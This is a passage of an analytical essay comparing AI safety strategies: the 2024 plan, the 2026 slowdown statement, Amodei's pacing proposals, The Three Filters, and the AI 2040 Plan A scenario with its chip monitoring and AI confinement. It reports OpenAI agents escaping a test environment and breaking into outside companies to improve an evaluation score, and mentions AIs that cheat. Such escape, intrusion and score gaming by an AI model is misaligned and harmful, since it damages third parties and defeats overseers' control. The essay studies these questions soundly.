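Under Convergence's rule for choosing between the two, the Leviathan is not worth attempting if the first powerful AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. The rule should instead compare the moratorium's chance of success with the chance that the AI is safe. If the AI has a 40% chance of having bad goals and a moratorium has a 30% chance of success, the rule rejects the Leviathan, although its AI would be safe 60% of the time. Even the corrected comparison ignores the Leviathan's other dangers.

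Defensive acceleration, the third candidate, has no nuclear counterpart, because one nuclear bomb cannot shield anyone from another, whereas AI might help people defend themselves as well as attack. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who proposes promoting technologies that favour defence and discouraging those that favour attack. The goal is a world where defence stays ahead permanently.

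Defensive acceleration is difficult because private companies follow profit, and often nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. If governments also have to slow dangerous AI everywhere, they face the same coordination problem as with a moratorium. Convergence thought defensive acceleration might work better as a supplement to another theory than on its own.

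### What makes a theory loose

A theory of victory can be precise and still be wrong. Hubinger's eight steps were precise enough for critics to say which ones they thought would fail. A loose theory is harder to test because it leaves out information critics would need.

A theory of victory may leave out the endgame, in which case nobody can tell whether the plan has worked. It may call for regulation or restraint without saying who will impose it, or skip a step between the work people do and the result they hope for. Its supporters may also never say what would make them give it up, which lets them explain away any setback.

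### The plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?*, a series of short posts from April 2026, reconstructs the plan that its author and many colleagues had followed two years earlier. The first stage was to buy time. AI companies would adopt responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary commitments to test models for dangerous capabilities and to stop development if the tests find them. A less popular alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and use that lead to work on safety.

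In the second stage, researchers would build AI systems that could make research two or three times as productive. They would keep these systems safe with makeshift methods that did not have to work on much stronger systems. In the third stage, they would turn the AI's work into technical and political solutions. People put the least effort into this last stage, and many hoped to "wing it".

The plan clearly named its actors, the AI companies and above all Anthropic, where supporters expected to do research, try out voluntary commitments and gain influence over the industry. But it had no endgame beyond the hope that superintelligence would go well, and its third stage was mostly missing. For example, if an AI assistant discovered a reliable but expensive alignment method, somebody would still have to make every other company use it. Supporters also had no criteria for when to stop relying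 on the companies, though the scaling policies set out when companies should stop building AI.

By 2026 the author had become more pessimistic for several reasons. Other companies had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and many of those policies never mentioned withdrawing a model. Anthropic had since loosened its own policy. AI had advanced so quickly that nobody could rule out the automation of nearly all coding by 2028. The more ambitious research programmes, including attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, had not produced major results. The US administration openly opposed "AI safety" and had antagonized the allies it would need for an international agreement.

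The author also thought that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so one company's mistake could become the whole field's. One reader called this an exaggeration, since many safety organisations are independent of Anthropic. Another thought it was false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical research, because many worrying behaviours do not appear in small models and outsiders have limited access to large ones.

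*Have we already lost?* still takes the view that the field had not lost. Some of its reasons for hope had not changed since 2024. For example, the American public distrusts AI, and almost nobody wants to die because of a misaligned system. Two reasons were new. The first was that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, so a plan that depended on a careful company taking the lead looked more realistic. The second was that the makeshift methods had kept working on stronger models than some people expected, and models had not developed coherent goals of their own or tried to sabotage the companies that built them.

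The second reason looked weaker three months later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to get a better score on an evaluation. The agents showed no sign of a long-term goal, but the methods for controlling them had plainly failed. Neither of the new reasons supplies the missing third stage. They make it more likely that researchers will have safe assistants and that a friendly company will be in the lead, but they do not explain how the danger ends.

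One commenter called it "the Constellation Plan", after an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and said others in the field had deliberately continued to pursue different plans.

### What the slowdown of 2026 is for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing AI down. They were not yet asking for a slowdown, but wanted the tools in case one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

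Zvi, a blogger who supports the statement, reproduces its full text in a long commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement gives three uses for the time: "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight."

Nate Soares of MIRI asked how each of these would help. He thought "emerging risks" could mean current models breaking out of test environments or future models replacing humanity, and suspected that readers would take it to mean the first while many signatories meant the second. He considered security measures futile against a superintelligence that improves itself, and did not see how oversight would solve the problem. He would have preferred an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

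Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the organisers had been right to choose it, because many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop". The signatories' remarks support him, since they show that people who disagreed about the endgame could sign the same statement because it didn't name one. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought humanity had to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll said the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences.

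People can reasonably prepare to slow down before they agree on when or why, but the preparations depend on the purpose. A few months' delay among American companies might need little more than an exemption from competition law, whereas a ban lasting decades would need a way to monitor computing power around the world. Xerxes, a signatory from Google DeepMind, wanted the option of a slowdown until people can test whether an AI will continue to behave well when it matters. He noted that they can currently test only whether it behaves well now.

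The statement led people to revise their published estimates, which the success stories in earlier debates had not done. As part of the research for Plan A, Kokotajlo had assigned probabilities to several broad courses AI development could take. He became considerably more optimistic that people would choose wisely, largely because of the statement, though he also cited other evidence from the previous two months. Zvi wrote that the statement had noticeably raised his hope of survival. Both became more hopeful because they learned how many influential people would support a slowdown.

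In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly and make "wise use of the time we gain". He was fairly specific about how to use that time. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted time for testing, interpretability and more careful company operations.

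Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the proposal, but in July he had said he wanted to give society time to "harden" against new AI capabilities, Axios reported. That purpose is close to defensive acceleration, while Amodei wants the extra year or two mainly for work inside AI companies.

Amodei also said who should act. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. But he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States, which gave China a reason to distrust the offer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President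 Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

The proposal is weakest on the endgame. Greatly reducing a risk over the next few years is not the same as reaching a state that stays safe for centuries. In a second essay, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complained that Amodei asserted this without arguing for it.

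The second essay says when Anthropic would give up its strategy. Amodei believed that people can build AI safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Outsiders will find this condition hard to check because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe rather than on a test result.

As a first step, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this absurdly little. He supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to twelve weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for, though Amodei had called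 the waiting period a small experiment.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, proposed a more exact alternative in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China would last, so an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a deal such as Plan A. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Unlike the July statement, his plan specifies in advance what would lead to a change of strategy, but it still depends on the American government being willing to pause first.

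### Whether the field shares a plan

People who work on AI safety may disagree about the overall plan as well as about slowing down. One informal piece of evidence comes from a newcomer with a background in business strategy, who attended an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area to learn what the plan was. After talking to about thirty people who worked on AI, the newcomer had found no agreement on a plan, and many of them did not think about how their own work fitted into one.

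The newcomer then proposed that the field adopt a single public plan and keep it until somebody offered a better one. People would ask of every project whether AI would be safe if the project succeeded completely. Even a way to control a misaligned superintelligence would fail this test unless somebody made every developer use it. The newcomer's draft had a similar gap, since it put worldwide enforcement of safety measures in a single box of the diagram. The newcomer thought a visible gap would at least attract people to work on it.

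These conversations are weak evidence. The newcomer met many of the thirty people at one event and did not publish the questions or a tally of the answers. A quick search also found at least one fairly complete plan, *The Narrow Path*, which begins with a pause in AI development. So the conversations suggest that people had not adopted a common plan, even though plans existed.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, is better documented. It reports interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe, and to say what the community had done.

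| What prevented the catastrophe | Experts who emphasized it |
|---|---|
| Technical solutions | 8 |
| Regulation | 7 |
| Spreading a safety mindset among AI developers | 6 |
| Better scientific understanding | 4 |
| Slowing or pausing AI development | 3 |

Some experts gave more than one answer, and some of the proposals are compatible. Five of the eight who favoured technical solutions wanted thorough safety tests, and the most popular kind of regulation was a requirement to pass such tests before releasing a model. But two experts were unenthusiastic about regulation, and one thought that proposals for a pause were a panicked response to baseless fears.

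The sample may overstate disagreement, because the interviewer looked for people with diverse opinions. It may also understate it, because nobody from MIRI was available, so one of the field's most distinctive positions is missing. The interviews also took place before the 2024 plan had visibly run into trouble.

Many of the experts were also vague about failure. The interviewer often had to press them for even one plausible account of a catastrophe, and four leaned towards thinking that events would be too complicated for any simple story. This suggests that the field lacks a clear picture of disaster as well as of success.

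One interview supports the scarcity hypothesis more directly. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, was less interested in which disaster was most likely than in the absence of any reassuring story. She said that if she didn't know why AI couldn't cause problems, she would assume it could, and she found that unacceptable. The missing story was part of her reason for alarm, but because she thought AI developers had failed to meet a standard of proof, which is different from finding disaster easier to imagine.

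### Three ways for a plan to fail

In July 2026, Amadori gave a much harsher assessment in *The Three Filters*, arguing that almost every plan for surviving superintelligence would fail even if its supporters achieved their aims. He works at ControlAI, which promotes international coordination and public awareness of the danger.

He started from the claim that superintelligence would give its owner a permanent advantage over everyone else. No government could then safely let a rival get it first, so a plan has to avoid three disasters.

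The first is war. A country that is losing the race will try to sabotage the leader. If the leader's project is too well protected for covert methods, the losing country may attack the leader's electrical grid, support a coup or invade. Amadori saw no reason to be confident that such a conflict would stop short of nuclear war.

The second disaster is a misaligned AI that kills everyone. Competition pushes developers to make their systems only as safe as customers require. A software engineer, for example, will use an AI that sometimes cheats as long as she usually catches it. This level of safety is weak evidence of how the AI will behave when a company hands its AI research over to it, because nobody has seen how it fails at that task. He also claimed that all alignment work improves AI's capabilities faster than its safety, because engineers can measure ability more easily than good behaviour.

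The third is a permanent dictatorship. If a careful company is about to build a safe superintelligence, its own government will take over the project, or a foreign government will steal it. Whoever ends up in charge could then rule the world permanently. This is an objection to the AI Leviathan and to the hope in the 2024 plan that a careful company might win the race.

Amadori concluded that the major powers have to agree to stop or slow the development of superintelligence and monitor each other, and that the public has to understand what is at stake.

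Readers objected that a ban would fail for the same reason as the other plans, since a single successful secret project could break it. Amadori answered that governments that understood the danger would see such a project as almost a declaration of war and would do whatever it took to detect one. A critic thought this might hold for a time, but expected that small countries and private groups would eventually be able to build superintelligence. Amadori conceded that a ban would not solve the problem indefinitely, but said it would give people extra decades to work out what to do. Convergence's standard requires centuries, so by that standard his proposal is a strategy without an endgame.

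Others disputed the claim about alignment work. Amadori's main example was training on human feedback, but one reader considered this a technique for making AI more capable that was only later applied to alignment. The same reader argued that research into how models work need not make them more capable. For example, researchers who find the part of a model that contains knowledge of bomb-making can remove it, but finding that no part of a model can do calculus doesn't show them how to add one.

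Another reader compared the essay to politics done by physicists. This reader thought Amadori was too sure that his framework covered every case and paid too little attention to the friction, uncertainty and caution of real governments.

Another possibility was that one country or company might gain a decisive lead before anyone else noticed. Amadori thought this very unlikely, and added that everyone else would still have to trust the winner. A reader who agreed with him pointed out that the winner would have to gain a surprise lead, solve alignment in time, keep out every spy and then act in humanity's interests. Soares had listed conditions in the same way to argue that survival in general was unlikely. But Amadori's own route also requires governments to understand the danger, reach an agreement, detect every serious violation and find a lasting solution before the agreement fails.

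### Missing stories, disagreement or hedging

A shortage of success stories partly explains why these plans are vague. The third stage of the 2024 plan was vague because few people had worked on it, and the newcomer found the same gap in other people's plans. But when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, his proposal still lacked a clear endgame, even though several detailed theories were available, including Plan A, published two months earlier. The shortage therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though a few months may be too short for a new story to have much influence.

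Disagreement is the explanation with the clearest support, because Zvi described how it worked in the case of the July statement. A more explicit text would have attracted fewer signatures, and the organisers chose to get more signatures. More success stories would not have helped them. People who want an indefinite ban and people who want a galaxy full of superintelligences might have found it harder to sign together if they had read detailed accounts of each other's hopes.

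Some people also think it is wise not to commit to one theory. A reader of Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* doubted that a single coherent plan was possible, or even desirable, for such a complex and uncertain problem. Richard Ngo, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, declined to explain how better science would prevent a catastrophe. He said he could make up answers but mostly tried not to, because new understanding helps in ways that people cannot predict. Convergence similarly advised supporting work that would help several theories, such as raising public awareness, when no theory is clearly best.

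But people can hedge without being vague. Lifland was unsure whether China would agree to a deal, so he said what to do in either case. The supporters of the 2024 plan, by contrast, mostly put off the question of how its third stage would turn AI research into lasting safety, and had not prepared several ways of doing it.

Putting it off also protected that stage from criticism. *Have we already lost?* could point to the failure of voluntary commitments because the scaling policies had described what companies were supposed to do, and the companies had then done less. Nobody could have made the same observation about a plan to improvise, because it wouldn't have described what anyone was supposed to do.

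## Detailed success scenarios, from 2022 to Plan A in 2026

Before Plan A, most attempts at an AI success story described either how to reach a good outcome or what the world would look like afterwards. Marius Hobbhahn and his co-authors modelled "What success looks like" (2022) on Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like". They described several ways to reach success, including one where alignment turns out to be easy and one where an accident leads to regulation, but said little about the world that would follow.

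Steven Byrnes did the reverse in "Four visions of Transformative AI success" (2024). He distinguished four futures that people seemed to be working towards: AIs that do what people want, AIs that act on their own judgment, people with greatly enhanced brains, and a world that does not build such AI. All four are end states, as is the future described in "What Success Might Look Like", the story that opens with a chief executive's breakfast.

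The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes both a good outcome and a way to reach it, but its authors did not recommend that path. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* compares it to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw that happens to succeed and so proves success was possible.

### What happens in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 after about a year's work. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it. In their announcement, *AI 2040*, they called the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

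The story begins on the path the team expects by default, which leads to superintelligence in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election. The next administration concludes that China will overtake the United States if only the United States slows down, so it proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced draw.

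This is arms control, which is an old idea, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* points out. The novelty is in the details. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave four principles for the deal:

1. Buy time, by forbidding the very rapid progress that would begin once AI systems did most AI research.
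2. Make the leading companies publish their research, including how they train their systems.
3. Spread AI widely, so that companies in several countries reach the same level.
4. Keep the progress reversible, so that nobody can race even faster than before if the deal fails.

Neither government trusts the other, so enforcement depends on controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control the new supply. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates this would find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the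 cost of a new data centre.

The team assumes that China might hide the other 1.5% and secretly train a military AI. They calculate that a project of this size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage and put its chance of success below 10%. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because it would gain from slowing America down even if the secret project failed.

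If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has built since the deal began. Each side might hold a kill switch for each of the other's data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without attacking its rival's territory. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

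In the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems under a limit that both governments raise together. In the middle of the decade, they stop at AIs that outperform the best human experts, and these AIs then do most of the world's work. The economy roughly doubles each year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live comfortably on a "citizen's dividend".

The story's solution to alignment starts with confining the AIs, because at first nobody knows whether they are trustworthy. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers use whatever honest work they can get from the AIs to make the next ones more trustworthy, then set billions of copies to work on the rest of the problem. In the best case, they replace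 current methods with a kind of AI whose good behaviour they can prove. If they fail, the pause can continue.

Around 2040, people hand aligned AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The AIs control the nuclear weapons, for example, and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the story, though Alexander thinks people could by then wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

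The team decided against a longer pause because they expect any deal to weaken. Arms treaties lapse, a hidden project would keep working, and better hardware would eventually let far more people train dangerous AI.

The plan does well on most of Convergence's tests for a theory of victory because it specifies the actors, the means of enforcement and a stable ending. But that ending may not keep humanity's options open, since people might never be able to take back the sovereignty layer.

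### A floor for other proposals

Kokotajlo gave Alexander several reasons for publishing something so strange, and the one Alexander remembers best is that Plan A is meant to be a floor for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules to beat China, people can ask what the proposal would lead to. If the outcome is worse than Plan A's, they should demand something better.

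This is a good question to ask about proposals that don't describe an ending, but it compares outcomes without considering how likely they are. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did. Together these figures imply about a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

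A plan with a worse outcome can therefore be a better use of effort. Suppose Plan A would cut the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 15%, and a campaign could make its adoption two percentage points more likely. That campaign would reduce the overall risk by 0.9 points. A modest law might cut the risk by only four points, but a campaign that made it 30 points more likely to pass would reduce the overall risk by 1.2 points.

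Greenblatt (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, nine months before Plan A appeared. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the most favourable political conditions and 75% when almost nobody tries to reduce it. He still thought that people should mostly prepare for conditions in between, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. When Plan A came out, he called it unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because he expected an incomplete version to bring much of the benefit. If he is right, the plan is more useful as a goal to work towards than as a minimum standard.

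Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, rejected the demand for a grand plan. He argued that societies have always managed new technology by trial and error, and that governments should keep their options open. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answered that a deal would give people ten years for trial and error, instead of a few months at most. This answer holds only if superintelligence is close.

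MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed alternative to Plan A. It proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, and includes the full text of an example agreement. It openly accepts several drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead in AI. Plan A includes a similar option, a complete shutdown called Plan S. The Plan A team did not recommend it because they thought it would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept, though one of them wrote in the comments that it might be better than Plan A.

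Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubted it would work because he expected people and AIs working on alignment together to settle on wrong answers. He liked it for the chance that the attempt would frighten leaders into a shutdown. In the comments under the AI Futures Project announcement, a contributor who had spent months on the scenario said he had seen better plans, but none written up in as much detail.

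### Would either government agree?

Many critics thought the American government would never do this. A commenter under the announcement argued that politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and connect them only if they already believe in a race to superintelligence. The commenter thought that if voters became frightened enough to demand drastic action, the government would be more likely to take over the AI companies, which is simpler to explain and has legal precedents.

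Zvi replied that political change usually looks naive until it suddenly happens, and gave the example of COVID-19, when governments closed much of the economy and handed out trillions of dollars. The pandemic shows that a crisis can make extreme policies possible, but not that a frightened government will pick the one a small group of forecasters had prepared. It could instead take over the companies, which would also be an extreme policy.

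China's agreement depends on its leaders believing that they are losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, doubts that they will. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and other areas. A confident rising power might see no need to sign one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of the scenario's authors conceded in the comments that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or did not see the danger of being a few months behind, but added that America would then have more reason to sign.

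That is only a partial answer, since both countries have to want the deal at the same time, and whichever is ahead must fear AI more than it values its lead. Two readers whom Zvi quotes thought China would accept equality but never permanent inferiority, while America would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, the two countries would not agree to any deal.

Richard Ngo, whom the team paid to criticize drafts, thought they had exaggerated the race. He expected AI to cause enough domestic political trouble to make both governments cautious. He also worried that safety advocates who treat a race as inevitable help to bring it about. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this position. In the interview, recorded less than three weeks after the release, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese companies depend heavily on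 American progress, so he expected a slowdown in the United States to slow China too.

For many critics the politics hardly mattered, because they did not expect superintelligence. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to begin. Vitalik Buterin was unsure. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, but would be closer to the team if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive around 2030. He considered the team's plan naive, but less naive than the alternatives. He suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more willing to slow down. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because people had already passed many supposed red lines without stopping.

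### Who would hold the power

Krier's more serious objection was that Plan A would give governments tools for repression. He thought states had committed most of the worst abuses of the past, yet the team worried mainly about companies. The technology writer Ramez Naam accepted that the team's intentions were anti-authoritarian, but called their proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

The team replied that the American government already has most of these powers. The president can use emergency law to direct a company's work, or export controls to stop it from selling its models. The team also argued that the monitoring equipment would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only insiders can see now. Alexander separately defended chip tracking in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He recalled a Washington insider's complaint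 that technologists respond to ordinary regulation as if only a world dictatorship could enforce it.

These replies are fairly convincing about chips and research, but less so about what people say to their AIs. The LessWrong critique examines the scenario's limits on private use, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip. Systems that keep no record of users' requests could run on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100s worldwide. Another 100 million could run with partial privacy, and 100 billion with none. At those limits, fully private use would make up about one millionth of the total, in a world where people rely on AI for almost everything.

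The author who had answered on China said in the comments that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private use and without its ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to download, so the critics could have much of what they wanted. But another commenter argued that for any version with protections for the public, there is a nearly identical version without them, which the governments in charge would prefer. Plan A has elaborate penalties for a country that cheats its rival but, according to this commenter, nothing comparable for a government that spies on its own citizens.

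### Ten years of agreement

When Hobbhahn first read the scenario, he thought too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was still the best plan available. Zvi answered that any detailed account of the future, including the true one, contains unlikely events. This is a fair defence of the details that could change without ruining the story, but it doesn't cover the steps that have no substitute.

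The team openly assumes that the United States decides to seek a deal, which may be the least likely of these steps. The least supported step is a later one, in which two rival governments have to agree repeatedly, for about ten years, on what is too dangerous to build.

The scenario gives an example from 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Such AI would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before its release. Chinese regulators approve it, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they bargain, threaten each other and yell, Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power.

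The LessWrong critique objects that the deal is incomplete. Countries sign agreements partly to get a procedure for settling disputes, but Plan A gives them no option between verbal protest and destroying each other's computers. The arrangement would last until 2040 only if several conditions held.

Both sides would have to interpret evidence in roughly the same way. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. To judge whether an AI project is dangerous, the two sides would have to rely on experts, who often disagree.

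The agreement would also require that neither side have much to gain from destroying the computers for some other reason. If America's economy depended on AI much more than China's, China might gain an advantage if both lost their data centres. American leaders would foresee this and might refuse to sign.

Inspectors would also have to notice cheating quickly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that computing power and banned techniques would pile up during the pause, until a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week. Kokotajlo's fourth principle partly deals with this, because the kill switches would remove the new computers, but not the techniques, which companies have to publish even when they are banned from using them. A failed deal would therefore leave the world more dangerous than before, with more countries able to race.

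Finally, the governments would have to settle nearly every serious dispute. If there were one a year for ten years, and each had an independent 90% chance of being settled peacefully, the deal would have about a 35% chance of surviving. If each had a 98% chance, the deal's chance would be about 82%. The odds might improve as the governments gained practice and trust, or worsen as the stakes grew.

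The author who replied to the critique said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thought even muddling through case by case, with full transparency, would be a significant improvement on the present. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than that the deal would hold until 2040.

The contributor who had seen better plans also suggested changing the plan so that governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue at the resulting slower pace. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances, and it would leave much less unused computing power for a cheat to exploit. It would probably mean giving up much of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive to people who dislike slowdowns.

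### Who has taken it up

Plan A quickly gave researchers something specific to disagree about. Boaz Barak of OpenAI did not agree with all of it but loved its push for transparency and wide access. Tom Davidson wrote about the accumulation of computing power, and Ngo about the race and the speed of the handover. Neither Barak's praise nor Krier's criticism was a decision by OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

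Plan A's clearest effects so far are on people who helped make it. Kokotajlo changed the order in which he wanted governments to act, and Lifland recommended a deal like Plan A in his reply to Amodei. Alexander recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology. But writing a success story did not make Kokotajlo expect success. He told 80,000 Hours that alignment was probably solvable if people carried out Plan A really well, though all things considered he did not think they would solve it in time.

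Plan A's influence will be difficult to separate from that of similar work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) had already argued that near-term research and government policy could make later agreements easier to verify. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government and industry develop verification technology together and build a fully verifiable data centre, so if the United States builds one, the idea may not have come from Plan A.

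*AI 2027*, a forecast of disaster, is the natural comparison for Plan A. Millions of people read it, according to 80,000 Hours, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance was one of them, though this doesn't show that it changed any policy. It had also been out for more than a year when Plan A appeared. The reactions to Plan A come mostly from its first few weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether companies or legislators will use it.

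Zvi expected that most people would never read the scenario and would reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring computers. Semafor described it as a proposal for a temporary pause in frontier AI research, although the plan has companies build expert-level AI before the long pause begins. Ngo had advised the team to remove all dates after the deal, because he thought many people would hear only that the team wanted to hand power to AIs by 2040.

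## Whether avoiding specific failures is enough

Someone who doubts that two governments could keep an agreement for ten years, as Plan A requires, might decide that people do not need a success story for AI. On this view, they only have to prevent the disasters that researchers have described, such as an AI escaping human control or a small group using AI to seize power. If they avoid every serious failure, the outcome is a success, even if nobody described it beforehand. Similarly, a doctor can keep a patient alive by preventing or treating everything that could kill him, without any account of how his life will go well.

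If this is right, the shortage of success stories has done little harm, and vague theories of victory are nothing to worry about. But the view combines a logical claim, that avoiding every failure guarantees success, with a practical one, that reducing known risks is the best use of the next hour or dollar. The logical claim is true only if the list of failures is complete, while the practical claim could be true even if the list has large gaps.

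### What counts as not failing

To complete a list of failures, people have to decide what counts as one. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* starts from two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a scenario in which AIs seek power against the intentions of their users and designers and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. Carlsmith counts only a loss of safety as failure. He calls safety with the benefits "victory" and safety without them "costly non-failure".

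He also separates three ways of not failing:

- **Avoiding the problem.** Nobody builds superintelligent agents. This is humanity's present situation, though he thought it might not last much longer.
- **Handling the problem.** People build such agents and stay safe, but can use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or under extreme restrictions.
- **Solving the problem.** People build such agents, stay safe, and can safely get the agents to do most of the useful work they are capable of.

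Someone who avoids or merely handles the problem can still achieve victory by getting the benefits another way, for example from large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people. Carlsmith mainly looked for paths to victory, but thought people should accept costly non-failure if necessary.

This helps the case for avoiding failures, because it means humanity can escape disaster without solving alignment. But Carlsmith's list of failures has only one item, loss of control, and people could avoid it and still end up with a terrible outcome. He counts the benefits as secured once some people are able to use superintelligent AI for good, even if they choose not to. A totalitarian regime that kept its AI under control and used it to oppress everyone would therefore meet his definition of victory. He was defining success at alignment, not success in general, so anyone who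 wants a good outcome overall has to add dictatorship to the list.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. It would keep people safe from loss of control, but they might never get the cures or the wealth. Some people would call that a success, while others would call it an existential catastrophe because of everything humanity would never get to do. Nobody can decide whether the ban belongs on the list of failures without some idea of what success is. That idea doesn't have to be a story, because people can have a standard for a good outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. The logical claim is therefore correct, but not much use to anyone whose list is unfinished.

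### The case for working on known risks

In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith argued carefully for something like the practical claim. He separated how hard the alignment problem is, which people cannot change, from how competently civilization responds, which they can partly change. The overall chance of success is the probability of each level of difficulty times the chance that people would cope with it, summed over all levels.

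Suppose alignment has a 40% chance of being easy, a 40% chance of being fairly hard and a 20% chance of being extremely hard, and that humanity's chances of coping are 95%, 50% and 5% respectively. The overall chance of success is then 59%. Improving the odds by ten percentage points in the fairly hard case adds four points to the total, while the same improvement in the extremely hard case adds two. Carlsmith wanted people to raise competence wherever extra effort does the most good, rather than try to guarantee safety however hard the problem is. He still thought the extreme case deserved work, and was disturbed by how many approaches seemed to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die."

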